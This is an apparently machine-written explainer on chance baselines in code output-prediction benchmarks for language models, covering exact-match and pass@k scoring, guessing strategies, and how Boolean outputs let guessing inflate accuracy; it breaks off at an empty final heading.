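# Chance baselines in output-prediction benchmarks and the problem of Boolean outputs

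## What output-prediction benchmarks ask and how they are scored

Output prediction is the task of stating what a program returns on a given input without running it. To build an output-prediction benchmark for large language models, researchers collect several hundred programs, pair each one with an input, and run it to get the true output. A model's score is how often its answer matches that output.

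The chance level of an output-prediction benchmark is the score expected from a stated guessing strategy that does not work out the answers. It depends on what the programs return. If a program returns a list, there are so many possible lists that a guess is almost never right. If it returns a Boolean, which can only be True or False, a guess is right about half the time. Many benchmarks average scores over both kinds of problem.

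Here is one function of each sort, in the programming language Python:

```python
def unique(items):
    seen = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.append(x)
    return seen

def has_duplicates(items):
    seen = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.append(x)
    return len(seen) < len(items)
```

The functions `unique` and `has_duplicates` both loop through a list and add each value to `seen` the first time it appears. Only their last lines differ. For the input `[4, 7, 4, 1, 7]`, the loop adds 4, 7 and 1 and skips the second 4 and the second 7, which leaves `seen` as `[4, 7, 1]`. Then `unique` returns that list, and `has_duplicates` compares the list's length, 3, with the input's length, 5, and returns True. Tracing `has_duplicates` by hand takes the same steps as tracing `unique`, plus one comparison.

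### Exact match and pass@1

The usual scoring rule is exact match. *CodeMind* (2024), a framework for testing how models reason about code, defines the score as 1 if the predicted output equals the output of the real run and 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit, so on the `unique` problem, `[4, 7, 1, 7]` scores 0, the same as an answer that is not a list.

"Exact" refers to the value, not how it is typed. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that most later ones follow, inserts the model's answer into a Python assertion of the form `assert f(input) == answer` and runs it, so an extra space or a different style of quotation mark doesn't affect the score. Other graders are looser. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) accepts a response with several assertions if any one of them is correct, to avoid penalizing models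 that gave the right answer and then continued into further examples. That is harmless for `unique`, but for `has_duplicates`, a response that asserted True and then False would pass whatever the program did.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same problem differently on different tries. Benchmarks deal with this through a measure called pass@1, the share of sampled answers that are correct, averaged over the problems. It is the simplest case of pass@k, which comes from tests of code writing and gives the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers per problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing

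$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that none of k answers picked from the n is correct. When k = 1, it equals (n − c)/n, so pass@1 is c/n. A model that correctly answers True to the `has_duplicates` problem in seven samples out of ten scores 0.7 on it. When researchers draw a single answer per problem, as many now do, pass@1 is accuracy.

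For CRUXEval, Gu and colleagues drew 100 answers per problem from most models and 10 from the more expensive GPT models. They found that redrawing the problems changes a score by around 1.5 percentage points, compared with around 0.2 for redrawing the answers.

### Why researchers read the score as evidence of execution

A program's output depends on the steps that lead to it, and a mistake in one step usually carries through to the end. If a model keeps giving exact outputs, the natural explanation is that it got the steps right. Gu and colleagues call output prediction a direct test of the ability to execute code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, say that accurate prediction requires a model to simulate the whole execution. Spiess and colleagues treat it as a proxy for understanding code, arguing that developers also have to predict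 outputs when diagnosing a failure.

Some evidence fits this reading. In the original CRUXEval tests, GPT-4 scored 63% on output prediction when it answered directly and 81% when prompted to reason step by step first (chain of thought). On the reverse task, where the model sees the output and must find an input that produces it, the gain was smaller, from 67% to 75%. Gu and colleagues find this intuitive, since predicting an output only requires working through the program in order, while finding an input takes harder reasoning. Chain of thought did not help every model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small open model, dropped from 62.6% to 55.8% on output prediction when it reasoned step by step. They suspect that an error in one step led to a wrong final answer.

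The argument also requires that the model cannot run the program. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Codoku* that a coding agent (a model with a command line and other tools) can recover any output with a few tool calls and without understanding the code. Gu and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection by saying that a good code model ought to be able to predict outputs anyway, as a strong programmer can. In practice, researchers switch the tools off.

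The other condition, which gets less attention, is that a right answer must be hard to reach without following the program. That seems a fair assumption for `unique`, but plainly not for `has_duplicates`.

### CRUXEval and the benchmarks modelled on it

CRUXEval consists of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long and each with one input and its output. A language model, Code Llama 34B, wrote the functions. Gu and colleagues gave it the name of a method from Python's standard library and asked for a function that used the method, along with five test inputs. They did this with 69 string, list and dictionary methods, which produced 102,000 functions and 489,306 input–output pairs.

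CRUXEval is meant to contain only problems that a good programmer could solve in a minute or so without taking notes, so that it tests execution rather than arithmetic. Its filters removed functions that used floating-point operations or true division, took more than two seconds to run, or involved randomness. Integer operations had to involve at least one number no larger than 3. About 1,700 problems passed, and 800 were enough to rank models reliably.

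None of these filters is based on how many possible answers a problem has. Fourteen of the 47 string methods on the list, such as `endswith` and `isupper`, return True or False, so Boolean outputs were bound to get in. Strings are still the largest group, at 46% of outputs by the count in *Debugging code world models* (2026). One of the simple programs that GPT-4 kept getting wrong checks whether a piece of text ends in "kG". Gu and colleagues note that this problem has only two possible answers and that other models sometimes got it right, but they don't ask how many of those right answers were luck.

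Later work borrowed a lot from CRUXEval's design. The output questions in REval, a framework by Chen and colleagues, follow its format, an assertion with question marks in place of the answer. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a larger suite of coding tests, includes an output-prediction task called "code execution". Other researchers still gave models a program to read and no way to run it, but asked different questions about it.

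In one early variant, the model predicts which lines will run. *Predicting Code Coverage without Execution* (2023) set this task for whole functions and their tests, and REval narrows it to a single line, so the answer is yes or no. REval also asks what value and type a variable has after a certain line, and which line runs next. *CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes functions from 744 real software projects and asks which way a branch goes, how many times a loop repeats, and whether two pointers in a C program refer to the same place in memory. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the model two programs with no fixed input and asks whether they behave alike on every possible input.

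The running example, with the input `[4, 7, 4, 1, 7]`, gives one question of most of these types:

| Question | Answer | Yes/no or True/False? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does `unique` return? | `[4, 7, 1]` | No |
| What does `has_duplicates` return? | True | Yes |
| Does the `append` line ever run? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the `if` condition true on the third pass? | No, 4 is already in `seen` | Yes |
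| Which line runs after the `if` on the third pass? | The `for` line | No, but only two lines can follow |
| How many times does the loop repeat? | 5 | No |
| What does `seen` hold after the second pass? | `[4, 7]` | No |
| Would `has_duplicates` behave the same on every input with `!=` in place of `<`? | Yes, since `seen` is never longer than `items` | Yes |

The last column matters for interpreting the scores. Averaged over the 15 models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2024, accuracy was 61.0% on whether a line runs and 61.8% on outputs. These similar figures don't necessarily indicate similar skill, because coin flips would get about half of the first set right but cannot produce an answer to most output questions like the one about `unique`. EquiBench's reporting is more careful. Half of its 2,400 program pairs are equivalent, and it reports accuracies alongside the 50% baseline for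 random answers.

### Where scores stand in 2026

Models that reason step by step predict the outputs of short programs almost perfectly. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested deepseek-chat on 50 CRUXEval problems as a preliminary check. Accuracy was 0.98 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.88 with direct answers. On 85 REval problems, it was 1.00 and 0.89. These samples are small, and the CRUXEval gap is only five problems (49 correct against 44). Spiess and colleagues also found near-perfect accuracy in larger runs, with GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scoring about 99% on 684 of the original CRUXEval problems.

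Spiess and colleagues then kept the programs and changed the inputs. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to about 80%. GPT-5.2 predicted the correct output for every changed input on only 56% of the programs. Exposure to the published answers during training could explain the drop, since CRUXEval has been public since 2024, but Spiess and colleagues do not establish the cause. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.2's score on the published problems overstated how reliably it could predict the same programs' outputs.

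Longer runs leave more room for improvement. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), also from October, uses 400 cases built mostly from contest programs, each with one input that produces a shorter run and one that produces a longer run. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning set to high, predicted 93.0% of final outputs on the shorter runs and 77.0% on the longer ones. On the longer runs, it correctly predicted the values of the main variables at a given point about 65% of the time.

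With reasoning off, the same model scored 46.2% on the shorter runs. On the longer ones it still got 32.9% of the final outputs right, but only 7.8% of the variable states partway through a loop. The comparison is imperfect because a state answer usually contains several values, all of which must match. Still, a model that had reached those final outputs by tracking the variables should score higher than 7.8% on the variable states.

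Liu and Gao found something similar on a small scale when they checked 1,257 claims in deepseek-chat's written reasoning against what the programs did. Very few claims were wrong, but several of the wrong ones appeared in reasoning that still reached the correct answer. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* calls such predictions "suspiciously correct" and attributes them to reasoning shortcuts, hallucination or leaked test data. Plain guessing can also produce them, and when the output is a Boolean, a model can guess correctly without a shortcut or leaked data. This raises the question of how high a model could score without following the program.

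## How the set of possible answers fixes a guesser's score

A guesser's score depends on which answers are possible, how often each is correct, and how the guesser picks among them. Suppose a benchmark runs `has_duplicates` on many lists of five random digits. All five digits differ with probability (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6)/10⁵, or about 30%, so the function returns True on about 70% of the lists and False on about 30%. A model that ignores the digits can score from about 30% to 70%, depending on how often it guesses True.

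### Three ways to guess

Let $q_i$ be the share of problems whose correct answer is $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the guesser gives that answer. If the guesses have nothing to do with the problems, the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_i p_i q_i$$

A uniform guesser gives each of the K possible answers with probability 1/K. It therefore has a 1/K chance of matching the correct answer to any question, and its expected score is 1/K. Yauney and Mimno (2024) point out in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that this holds however unbalanced the answers are. For Boolean outputs, flipping a coin gets, on average, half of the questions whose answer is True and half of those whose answer is False right, so the expected score is 50% whether the split is 50/50 or 70/30.

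A base-rate guesser always gives the most common answer, so its score equals that answer's share of the correct answers. Here, always answering True scores 70%. This strategy requires knowing which answer is most common, because always answering False would score 30%.

The remaining strategy is to guess each answer as often as it is correct, saying True 70% of the time and False 30%. With $p_i = q_i$, the formula becomes the sum of the squared shares, 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

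| Guesser | Expected score | Booleans split 50/50 | Booleans split 70/30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1/K | 50% | 50% |
| Proportional | Sum of squared shares | 50% | 58% |
| Base-rate | Largest share | 50% | 70% |

Guessing in proportion to the answer shares never scores below uniform guessing or above always guessing the most common answer, and all three tie when the answers are balanced. The proportional guesser's score is the sum of squared shares. It exceeds the uniform guesser's score of 1/K by $\sum_i (q_i - 1/K)^2$, which can't be negative. It is also a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest share, which is the score for always guessing the most common answer. If 70% of the answers are True, for example, the proportional guesser has a 30% chance of being right each time it guesses False, compared with 70% if it had guessed True.

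In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrongly call proportional guessing the "Bayes-optimal random baseline", but they make good use of the general formula. They asked models to name the emotion in short pieces of speech, and set $p_i$ to how often the model gave each answer. In one test the models saw only transcripts with no emotional content, so "neutral" was always correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6%, compared with 12.5% for a uniform guesser. But a guesser that said "neutral" as often as Gemini did, without reading anything, would also have scored 96.6%.

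Uneven splits are easy to produce, by accident or on purpose. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that 72 of the 100 chatbot responses in its accompanying dataset meet its standard for factual accuracy. A grader that passed every response would score 72% on that criterion, while coin flips would average 50%.

### Which answers are plausible

The type of an answer is a poor guide to K. If the last line of `has_duplicates` is changed to `return len(seen)`, the function returns an integer, the number of different values in the list. A list of five items can only give 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, even though there are infinitely many integers. A guesser that picks uniformly among those five answers scores 20%. If the items are random digits, the answer is 4 for 50.4% of lists, so always guessing 4 scores about the same as flipping a coin for a Boolean.

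Plenty of ordinary code returns the same few values often. Comparison functions often return −1, 0 or 1. Python's `find` and `rfind` methods return the position of one string inside another, or −1 if it isn't there. In one failure in *Debugging code world models*, the correct answer to an `rfind` call is −1 and the model answered 1. A guesser that always answered −1 would have got that call right, along with every other search that finds nothing. Similarly, a function that filters a list may well return an empty list on many inputs.

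A decimal number can be guessable too, if people tend to report the same few values. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives commonly reported p-values as an example. Its rubric for finding flawed tasks counts guessability as at least a moderate problem when the expected pass rate from guessing, including guesses based on surface features, is 10% or more. Any task with ten or fewer equally likely answers meets that threshold, and a Boolean task far exceeds it. The rubric's worst rating also requires clear evidence that the model actually guessed the answer.

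A huge answer space doesn't guarantee a low chance level either. Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *CyberSOCEval*, test models on malware reports with multiple-choice questions where several options can be right, and an answer counts only if it includes every right option and no wrong one. Nine options can form 511 different non-empty answers, so a uniform guesser would score 0.2%. But 236 of the 608 questions have just one right option. A guesser that always picks a single option at random scores

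$$\frac{236}{608} \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 4.3\%$$

which is more than twenty times as much. Deason and colleagues also work out a guesser that first picks at random how many options to select, and it scores 0.63%. The models they tested scored between 23% and 34%, so the choice of guesser makes little difference to their conclusions. For a model scoring 5%, it would decide whether the model had beaten chance at all.

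### Guessers that read part of the problem

All of these guessers ignore the individual problem. A better one can guess from an easy feature of the input, such as its length. Suppose half the lists given to `has_duplicates` have three random digits and the other half have seven. The short lists contain a repeat 28% of the time and the long ones 94% of the time. Always answering True scores 61%, while answering True for long lists and False for short ones scores 83% without comparing any digits.

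*HOB-VL* (Wang, Anand and Narang, 2026) measures how accurate a predictor can be with this sort of partial reading. The benchmark's 6,000 yes/no questions about images each combine ten statements, such as "Object A is blue", using AND, OR and NOT, and Yes is correct for exactly half the questions. For each question, the paper calculates the best accuracy a predictor could achieve if it knew the truth values of two of the statements and nothing about the other eight.

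A small example shows how the calculation works. Take a rule that returns Yes when at least two of three statements are true, and suppose the predictor knows the first two. If both are true the answer is Yes, and if both are false it is No. If they differ, the third statement decides, and the predictor is right half the time. The two known statements agree in half of all cases, so the predictor scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. HOB-VL's version does this over all 1,024 combinations of ten truth values and keeps the best pair:

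$$A_2 = \max_{\text{pairs}} \; \frac{1}{1024} \sum_{\text{4 value combinations}} \max(n_{\text{Yes}}, n_{\text{No}})$$

Here $n_{\text{Yes}}$ and $n_{\text{No}}$ count how many of the combinations that match the two known values lead to each answer.

The predictor's accuracy varies a lot with the rule. When the answer depends on whether an odd number of the ten statements are true, knowing two of them doesn't help, and the predictor stays at 50%. For one family of rules built from chains of short conditions, it scores between 68% and 84%. Wang and colleagues count 3,030 questions on which no two-statement predictor does better than 60%, so at least one does on each of the other 2,970. The benchmark's answers are perfectly balanced, so the uniform, proportional and base-rate guessers would all score 50%.

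Models don't necessarily use the shortcuts available to them. Eight model configurations with reasoning off or minimal scored between 48.5% and 50.6%, so they gained nothing from the shortcuts or the images. The vision model GLM-4.6V-FlashX with reasoning on may have used one. On questions written in logical notation, it scored 85.5% where two statements predict the answer more than 70% of the time, and 53.4% where they predict it at most 55% of the time. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that the model relied on two statements, because the two groups also contain different kinds of rule, and the predictable kinds may be easier to work out in full.

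They also tried a cruder shortcut, which uses only the formula's outermost operator and gives the more common answer for that operator. It scored 52.5%, and even that is slightly inflated, because they found the rule and tested it on the same questions.

### Benchmarks with several kinds of answer

Expected scores add up problem by problem, so the chance level of a mixed benchmark is the average of the chance levels of its problems:

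$$\text{chance level} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

where $c_j$ is the guesser's chance of being right on problem $j$. Take a benchmark of 800 problems, of which 20% are Boolean and the rest have so many plausible answers that guessing is hopeless. A uniform guesser scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 10%. If the Booleans split 70/30, a base-rate guesser scores 14%. If another 10% of the problems are integers like the count of different digits, where one answer is right half the time, a guesser that knows this adds 5 points and reaches 19%.

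These are expected values, and any one run of guesses will differ from them slightly. Coin flips on the 160 Boolean problems get 80 right on average, give or take about 6, and a difference of 6 changes the score on the whole benchmark by less than one point.

When the number of options K varies between questions, a uniform guesser's expected score is the average of 1/K. If half the questions have two options and half have ten, the guesser scores (50% + 10%)/2 = 30%. Averaging the number of options first would give six, and a chance level of only 17%, which is too low because the questions with few options contribute most of the guesser's score.

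*Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) applies this kind of average to exam questions with different numbers of options. Two small models, Mathstral and LLaMA, scored 21.9% and 31.0%, neither significantly above chance. The number of options also varies in HOB-VL's other task, where the model must pick the object that fits a description from a list. Uniform guessing scores 16.9% on this task, and always answering object B, which is on every list, scores 19.2%.

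### Several tries at each problem

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right, is much kinder to guessers than accuracy is. A uniform guess misses with probability 1 − 1/K. If the guesses are independent, all k of them miss with probability (1 − 1/K)^k, so the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^k$$

For a Boolean and five tries, this is 1 − 1/32, or about 97%.

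| Plausible answers (K) | 1 try | 5 tries | 32 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (Boolean) | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 16% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

On the benchmark with 20% Booleans, five tries raise the uniform guesser's score from 10% to 19%. Extra tries don't help the base-rate guesser, which repeats the same answer every time. With Booleans split 70/30, it is the best of the three guessers on a single try but the worst on five, because its pass@5 is still 70%, while the proportional guesser reaches 95% and the uniform guesser 97%.

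Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Pass@k* how this can distort a comparison. Their hypothetical model A solves every problem with probability 0.5, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but with five tries A reaches 97% and B stays at 50%. On a Boolean benchmark, A could get these scores by guessing at random.

One real example is a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with no further training on the task, reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 tries per question. A uniform guesser over the 30 answers would get 99% of the questions right within 136 tries each, so the perfect score is no evidence that the model can solve them.

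Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the answers are right. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of this measure over all values of τ:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

As k grows, the weight shifts towards τ = 0, where a single lucky answer is enough. Across five sets of maths problems, the same Qwen model was right at least 20% of the time on 14.9% of the problems, but at least 80% of the time on only 1.1%. A model with a low success rate may be guessing, but it may also be reasoning its way to a hard answer once in ten attempts. Guessing and reasoning are harder to tell apart when there are fewer possible answers.

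For Booleans, τ must be well above 0.5 to be useful, because a coin flipper gets half its tries right on average at every problem. The number of tries also matters. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) uses the binomial distribution to calculate how often a guesser that answers the same five-option question ten times gets at least a given number right. It gets six or more right only 0.6% of the time. With two options, that rises to 38%, and it falls to 1% only when the threshold is raised to nine.

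Several research groups keep guessable questions out of pass@k. *ProxyThinker* (2025) removes all multiple-choice problems from a set of visual maths questions, leaving 114. *INFUSER* (2026) also leaves out benchmarks that are purely multiple choice. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead limits k to 32, on the grounds that moderate values keep the focus on reasoning rather than repeated guessing. That limit is reasonable when the answers are large numbers, but with Booleans even five tries are too many.

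### The best of several prompts or runs

Researchers often try several prompts, or run a model several times, and report the best total score. This raises a guesser's score too, but far less than pass@k does, because all the answers must come from the same run. On 160 balanced Boolean problems, the best of five runs of coin flips scores about 55% on average, while pass@5 over the same runs is 97%.

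Yauney and Mimno argue that the best of t prompts should have to beat the best of t random guessers. With n problems and a chance p of guessing each one, the number of right answers in one run follows a binomial distribution. If F(x) is the probability that a run gets at most x answers right, the probability that all t runs do is F(x)^t, and the expected best score follows from that:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{x=0}^{n} x \left[ F(x)^t - F(x-1)^t \right]$$

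For 100 two-way questions and ten prompts, the baseline rises from 50% to 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, the same rise would take more than 10,000 prompts.

Coin flips score 58% or more on 100 questions about 7% of the time, so a model that scores 58% in its only run has probably done better than chance. If 58% was the best of ten runs, the best of ten sets of coin flips would match or beat it about half the time.

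Yauney and Mimno tested this on six small models and 16 tasks, picking the best of up to 200 sets of worked examples to put in the prompt. Of 288 results, 255 beat the ordinary chance level, but only 199 beat the stronger one. So 22% of the results that beat ordinary chance were no better than the best of equally many random guessers. The share was between 3% and 10% in other researchers' published results, where the models were stronger, fewer prompts had been tried, or the test sets were larger.

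The stronger baseline has drawbacks. Yauney and Mimno used both baselines to predict whether a chosen prompt would beat chance on new questions. The stronger one was right slightly less often, 79% of the time against 82%, though it made fewer false predictions of success. It also treats the runs as independent. Different prompts to the same model tend to produce many of the same answers, which makes a lucky run less likely, so the baseline is probably too strict in practice. Finally, it requires knowing t, the number of times the test questions were used. In a random sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference, three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave t.

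### When the answer types are unknown

Working out any of these chance levels for a published score requires knowing the correct answers. This complicates interpreting *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, an October 2026 study that asked models for both final outputs and the values of variables. On sets of 400 cases each, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, run with reasoning off, got 12.2% of the final outputs right on shorter runs and 13.0% on longer ones. It got 0.0% of the variable states right, both partway through a loop and just after it.

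Guessing would produce a gap like this, because the chances of guessing each value in a state multiply. If three unrelated values each have five plausible options, a uniform guesser has a 1/125 chance, or 0.8%, of getting all three right. In the study's worked example, the state after the loop is 251502, 2 and 2, and the program's final output is 251502, so a correct state includes the correct output and two more values.

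The score also didn't fall on the longer runs, which is consistent with guessing, since a guesser should do no worse on a longer run if the mix of answers stays the same. With reasoning on, the same model dropped from 82.0% to 44.2%. If coin flips explained all of the correct final outputs, about a quarter of the programs would need to have two plausible answers. That is possible for a benchmark made mostly of contest problems, which often ask for a Yes or No.

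But the state questions also use a modified program, stop it at a set point and require the answer in a structured format. Their longer inputs can change which branches run and what the answers look like. A model that could follow some programs to the end might still fail every state question because those questions are harder. The study doesn't report how many outputs were Boolean or had only a few plausible values, so its scores fit both explanations. Splitting the final outputs by answer type would help distinguish them, because nearly all of a guesser's 50 or so correct answers should be on problems with few plausible answers.

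## Why accuracy on Boolean problems overstates reasoning

Suppose a model can trace `has_duplicates` correctly on 20 of 100 input lists and guesses True or False at random on the other 80. It gets about 40 of those guesses right, so its accuracy is about 60%, three times the 20% it traced.

The know-or-guess model turns this into a formula. It assumes that a language model either works out an answer correctly or picks at random among the K possible answers. If it works out a share s of the problems, its expected accuracy is

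$$a = s + \frac{1-s}{K}$$

For Booleans, K = 2 and this simplifies to (1 + s)/2.

| Share worked out (s) | Accuracy, unguessable answers | Accuracy, five answers | Accuracy, Booleans | Share of correct Boolean answers that were lucky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 36% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 80% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 92% | 95% | 5% |

### Hidden failures and smaller gaps

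A model that guesses on the Boolean problems it can't work out will get about half of them right, so its error rate counts only about half of its failures. At s = 0.2, the model fails to work out 80 problems in 100 but gets only about 40 wrong.

Guessing also halves the gap between models. A model at s = 0.6 works out 40 more problems in 100 than one at s = 0.2, but scores only 20 points higher. With five possible answers, the gap would be 32 points. The weaker model fails to work out twice as many problems (80 against 40), and its error rate is still twice as high (40% against 20%) because guessing halves the errors of both models.

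If a model solves a share s of Boolean problems by reasoning and guesses on the rest, its accuracy overstates its reasoning by (1 − s)/2, which approaches zero as s approaches 1. The best models now get about 99% of CRUXEval's published problems right, so guessing would add little to their scores. It matters much more when reasoning is off. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro got 91.5% of final outputs right on the shorter runs with reasoning on and 19.2% with it off. GPT-5.6 Sol got 46.2% with reasoning off. If the two reasoning-off scores were the models' values of s on a set of Boolean problems, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 73.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 59.6%, and the gap between them would fall from 27 points to 13.5. With reasoning on, guessing would add only about 4 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 91.5%.

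Changes in answers between the shorter and longer runs of the same program may also be a sign of guessing. A model that can work out the longer run should usually manage the shorter one too, so most changes should be from right on the shorter run to wrong on the longer one. On the Python programs with reasoning on, 339 answers went from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right. With reasoning off, the counts were 189 and 121. Lucky guesses change in both directions about equally often, so guessing would bring the two counts closer. But the two inputs differ in more than the length of the run, so some of the longer runs may have had easier answers.

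### How many Boolean problems it takes

A Boolean answer also carries less information than one that is hard to guess. CRUXEval has about 49 Boolean problems. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

which is about 7 points for a = 0.5 and n = 49. Since s = 2a − 1, an error in a doubles when converted to s, so the standard error of s is about 14 points. A model that scores about 50% on these problems could be guessing every time, or it could be working out a quarter of them.

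The standard error of s is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$ for unguessable answers and $\sqrt{(1-s^2)/n}$ for Booleans. Estimating s equally well therefore takes 1 + 1/s times as many Boolean problems, which is 6 times as many at s = 0.2 and 2.7 times as many at s = 0.6. Even when s is close to 1, it takes about twice as many, because guessing hides half of the few remaining failures.

Drawing several answers per problem recovers much of this loss if the model makes a new, independent guess each time. At s = 0.6 with 49 problems, drawing ten answers per problem instead of one reduces the standard error of s from 11.4 points to 7.6. If the problems couldn't be guessed, it would be 7.0 points. If the model always repeats its first guess, the extra answers don't reduce the standard error.

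### Where the formula breaks down

Even a model that follows the program instead of guessing can make a mistake and still end up with the right Boolean. With the input `[4, 7, 4, 1, 7]` again, a model might overlook that the second 4 is already in `seen` and add it. If it then handles the second 7 correctly, it ends with `seen` as `[4, 7, 4, 1]`, which is the wrong answer for `unique`. But the list's length is 4, which is still less than 5, so the answer for `has_duplicates` is still True.

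The formula can also go wrong when a model favours one answer. 1/K must then be replaced by the chance level of the model's guessing strategy on the problems it couldn't work out, which may differ from the chance level on the whole set. For example, if 70 of 100 lists contain a repeat, and a model spots the repeat in 20 of them and answers True to the other 80, the formula with s = 0.2 and a chance level of 70% gives 76%. But the model is right about only the 70 lists with a repeat, so it scores 70%, the same as a model that always answers True without reading the list.

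An accuracy below 50% would make s negative, which is impossible. Roy and colleagues found that some open models scored below 50% on yes/no questions about branches and pointers, and described this as worse than random guessing. There were only 49 pointer questions, though, and random guessing on an odd number of questions scores below 50% half the time. On the 232 branch questions, the standard error is 3.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain scores below about 43%. A model could score that low by consistently misreading the code, leaning towards the less common answer, or not answering in the required format.

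### Booleans compared with other outputs

If guessing inflates Boolean scores, models should make fewer mistakes on Boolean problems than on others of equal difficulty. *Debugging code world models* (February 2026) allows a rough test. It examines Meta's Code World Model (CWM), a language model trained on records of running Python programs. Before answering, CWM writes out each executed line and the values of the variables. The problems came from CRUXEval and from HumanEval, an older set of programming problems whose test cases served as output questions.

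Booleans make up 6.1% of the CRUXEval outputs but 3.5% of CWM's wrong answers. On HumanEval they make up 19.2% of the outputs and 6.2% of the wrong answers. Converting these shares into counts gives an approximate accuracy for each type:

| Output type | CRUXEval problems | Wrong | Accuracy | HumanEval problems | Wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String | 371 | 83 | 78% | 124 | 14 | 89% |
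| List | 197 | 10 | 95% | 178 | 8 | 96% |
| Integer | 97 | 13 | 87% | 228 | 6 | 97% |
| Dictionary | 67 | 0 | 100% | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Boolean | 49 | 4 | 92% | 139 | 2 | 99% |
| Tuple | 16 | 3 | 81% | 34 | 0 | 100% |

The table omits a few rare types. It also counts only wrong answers as failures, although CWM ran out of space before finishing on 6 CRUXEval problems and about 30 HumanEval problems. The HumanEval accuracies are less certain because CWM left almost as many problems unfinished as it got wrong (32).

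The formula seems at first to predict Boolean accuracy well. CWM got 85.4% of the non-Boolean CRUXEval problems right. Using that figure as s gives a predicted Boolean accuracy of 92.7%, and the actual accuracy is 91.8%. On HumanEval, the prediction is 97.4% and the actual accuracy is 98.6%.

However, the match on CRUXEval depends on the strings. Without them, CWM's accuracy on the remaining non-Boolean problems is 92.9%, so Booleans no longer have an advantage. CWM is more accurate on lists and dictionaries than on Booleans, even though a guess at a whole list or dictionary would almost never be right. On HumanEval, CWM is still more accurate on Booleans than on the other non-string types (98.6% against 96.5%), but it got only two Boolean answers wrong, so the difference could easily be chance.

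*Debugging code world models* attributes most of CWM's failures on strings to tokenization, which has little to do with the number of possible answers. Language models process text as tokens, chunks of one or more characters, and the same characters can end up in different tokens depending on what is next to them. For example, the separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when CWM reads `a-.-.b`, and CWM gives the wrong result for splitting the string at the separator.

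A separate experiment kept the program structure fixed and changed the data type. Each program nested five small functions. CWM got all ten problems right for each of seven non-string data types, including Booleans, lists and dictionaries, but only 25 of 100 for strings. A perfect score is weaker evidence for Booleans than for lists, because a model with s = 0.7 would get ten Booleans right about 20% of the time and ten lists right about 3% of the time. The Boolean problems were also very simple, since three of the five available functions return their input unchanged and the other two flip it. The answer therefore depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even.

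Rewriting the code without changing its output can also raise accuracy. The paper split nested expressions into separate steps and replaced some string searches with loops over single characters, and CWM's accuracy on CRUXEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%. The paper rewrote only the problems CWM had failed, so the score could not fall, and a few of the gains may have been luck on a second try.

The type of an output is also a poor guide to the work needed to produce it. Many of CRUXEval's Boolean problems probably involve strings, through methods such as `endswith`. The formula predicts 89% accuracy if the Boolean problems are as hard for CWM as the string problems, and 97% if they are as hard as the list problems. The observed 92% has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is compatible with both. A gap in accuracy between output types therefore can't be treated as a measure of guessing.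 It would be fairer to compare pairs of functions such as `unique` and `has_duplicates`, which share a loop and an input.

### Results from other models

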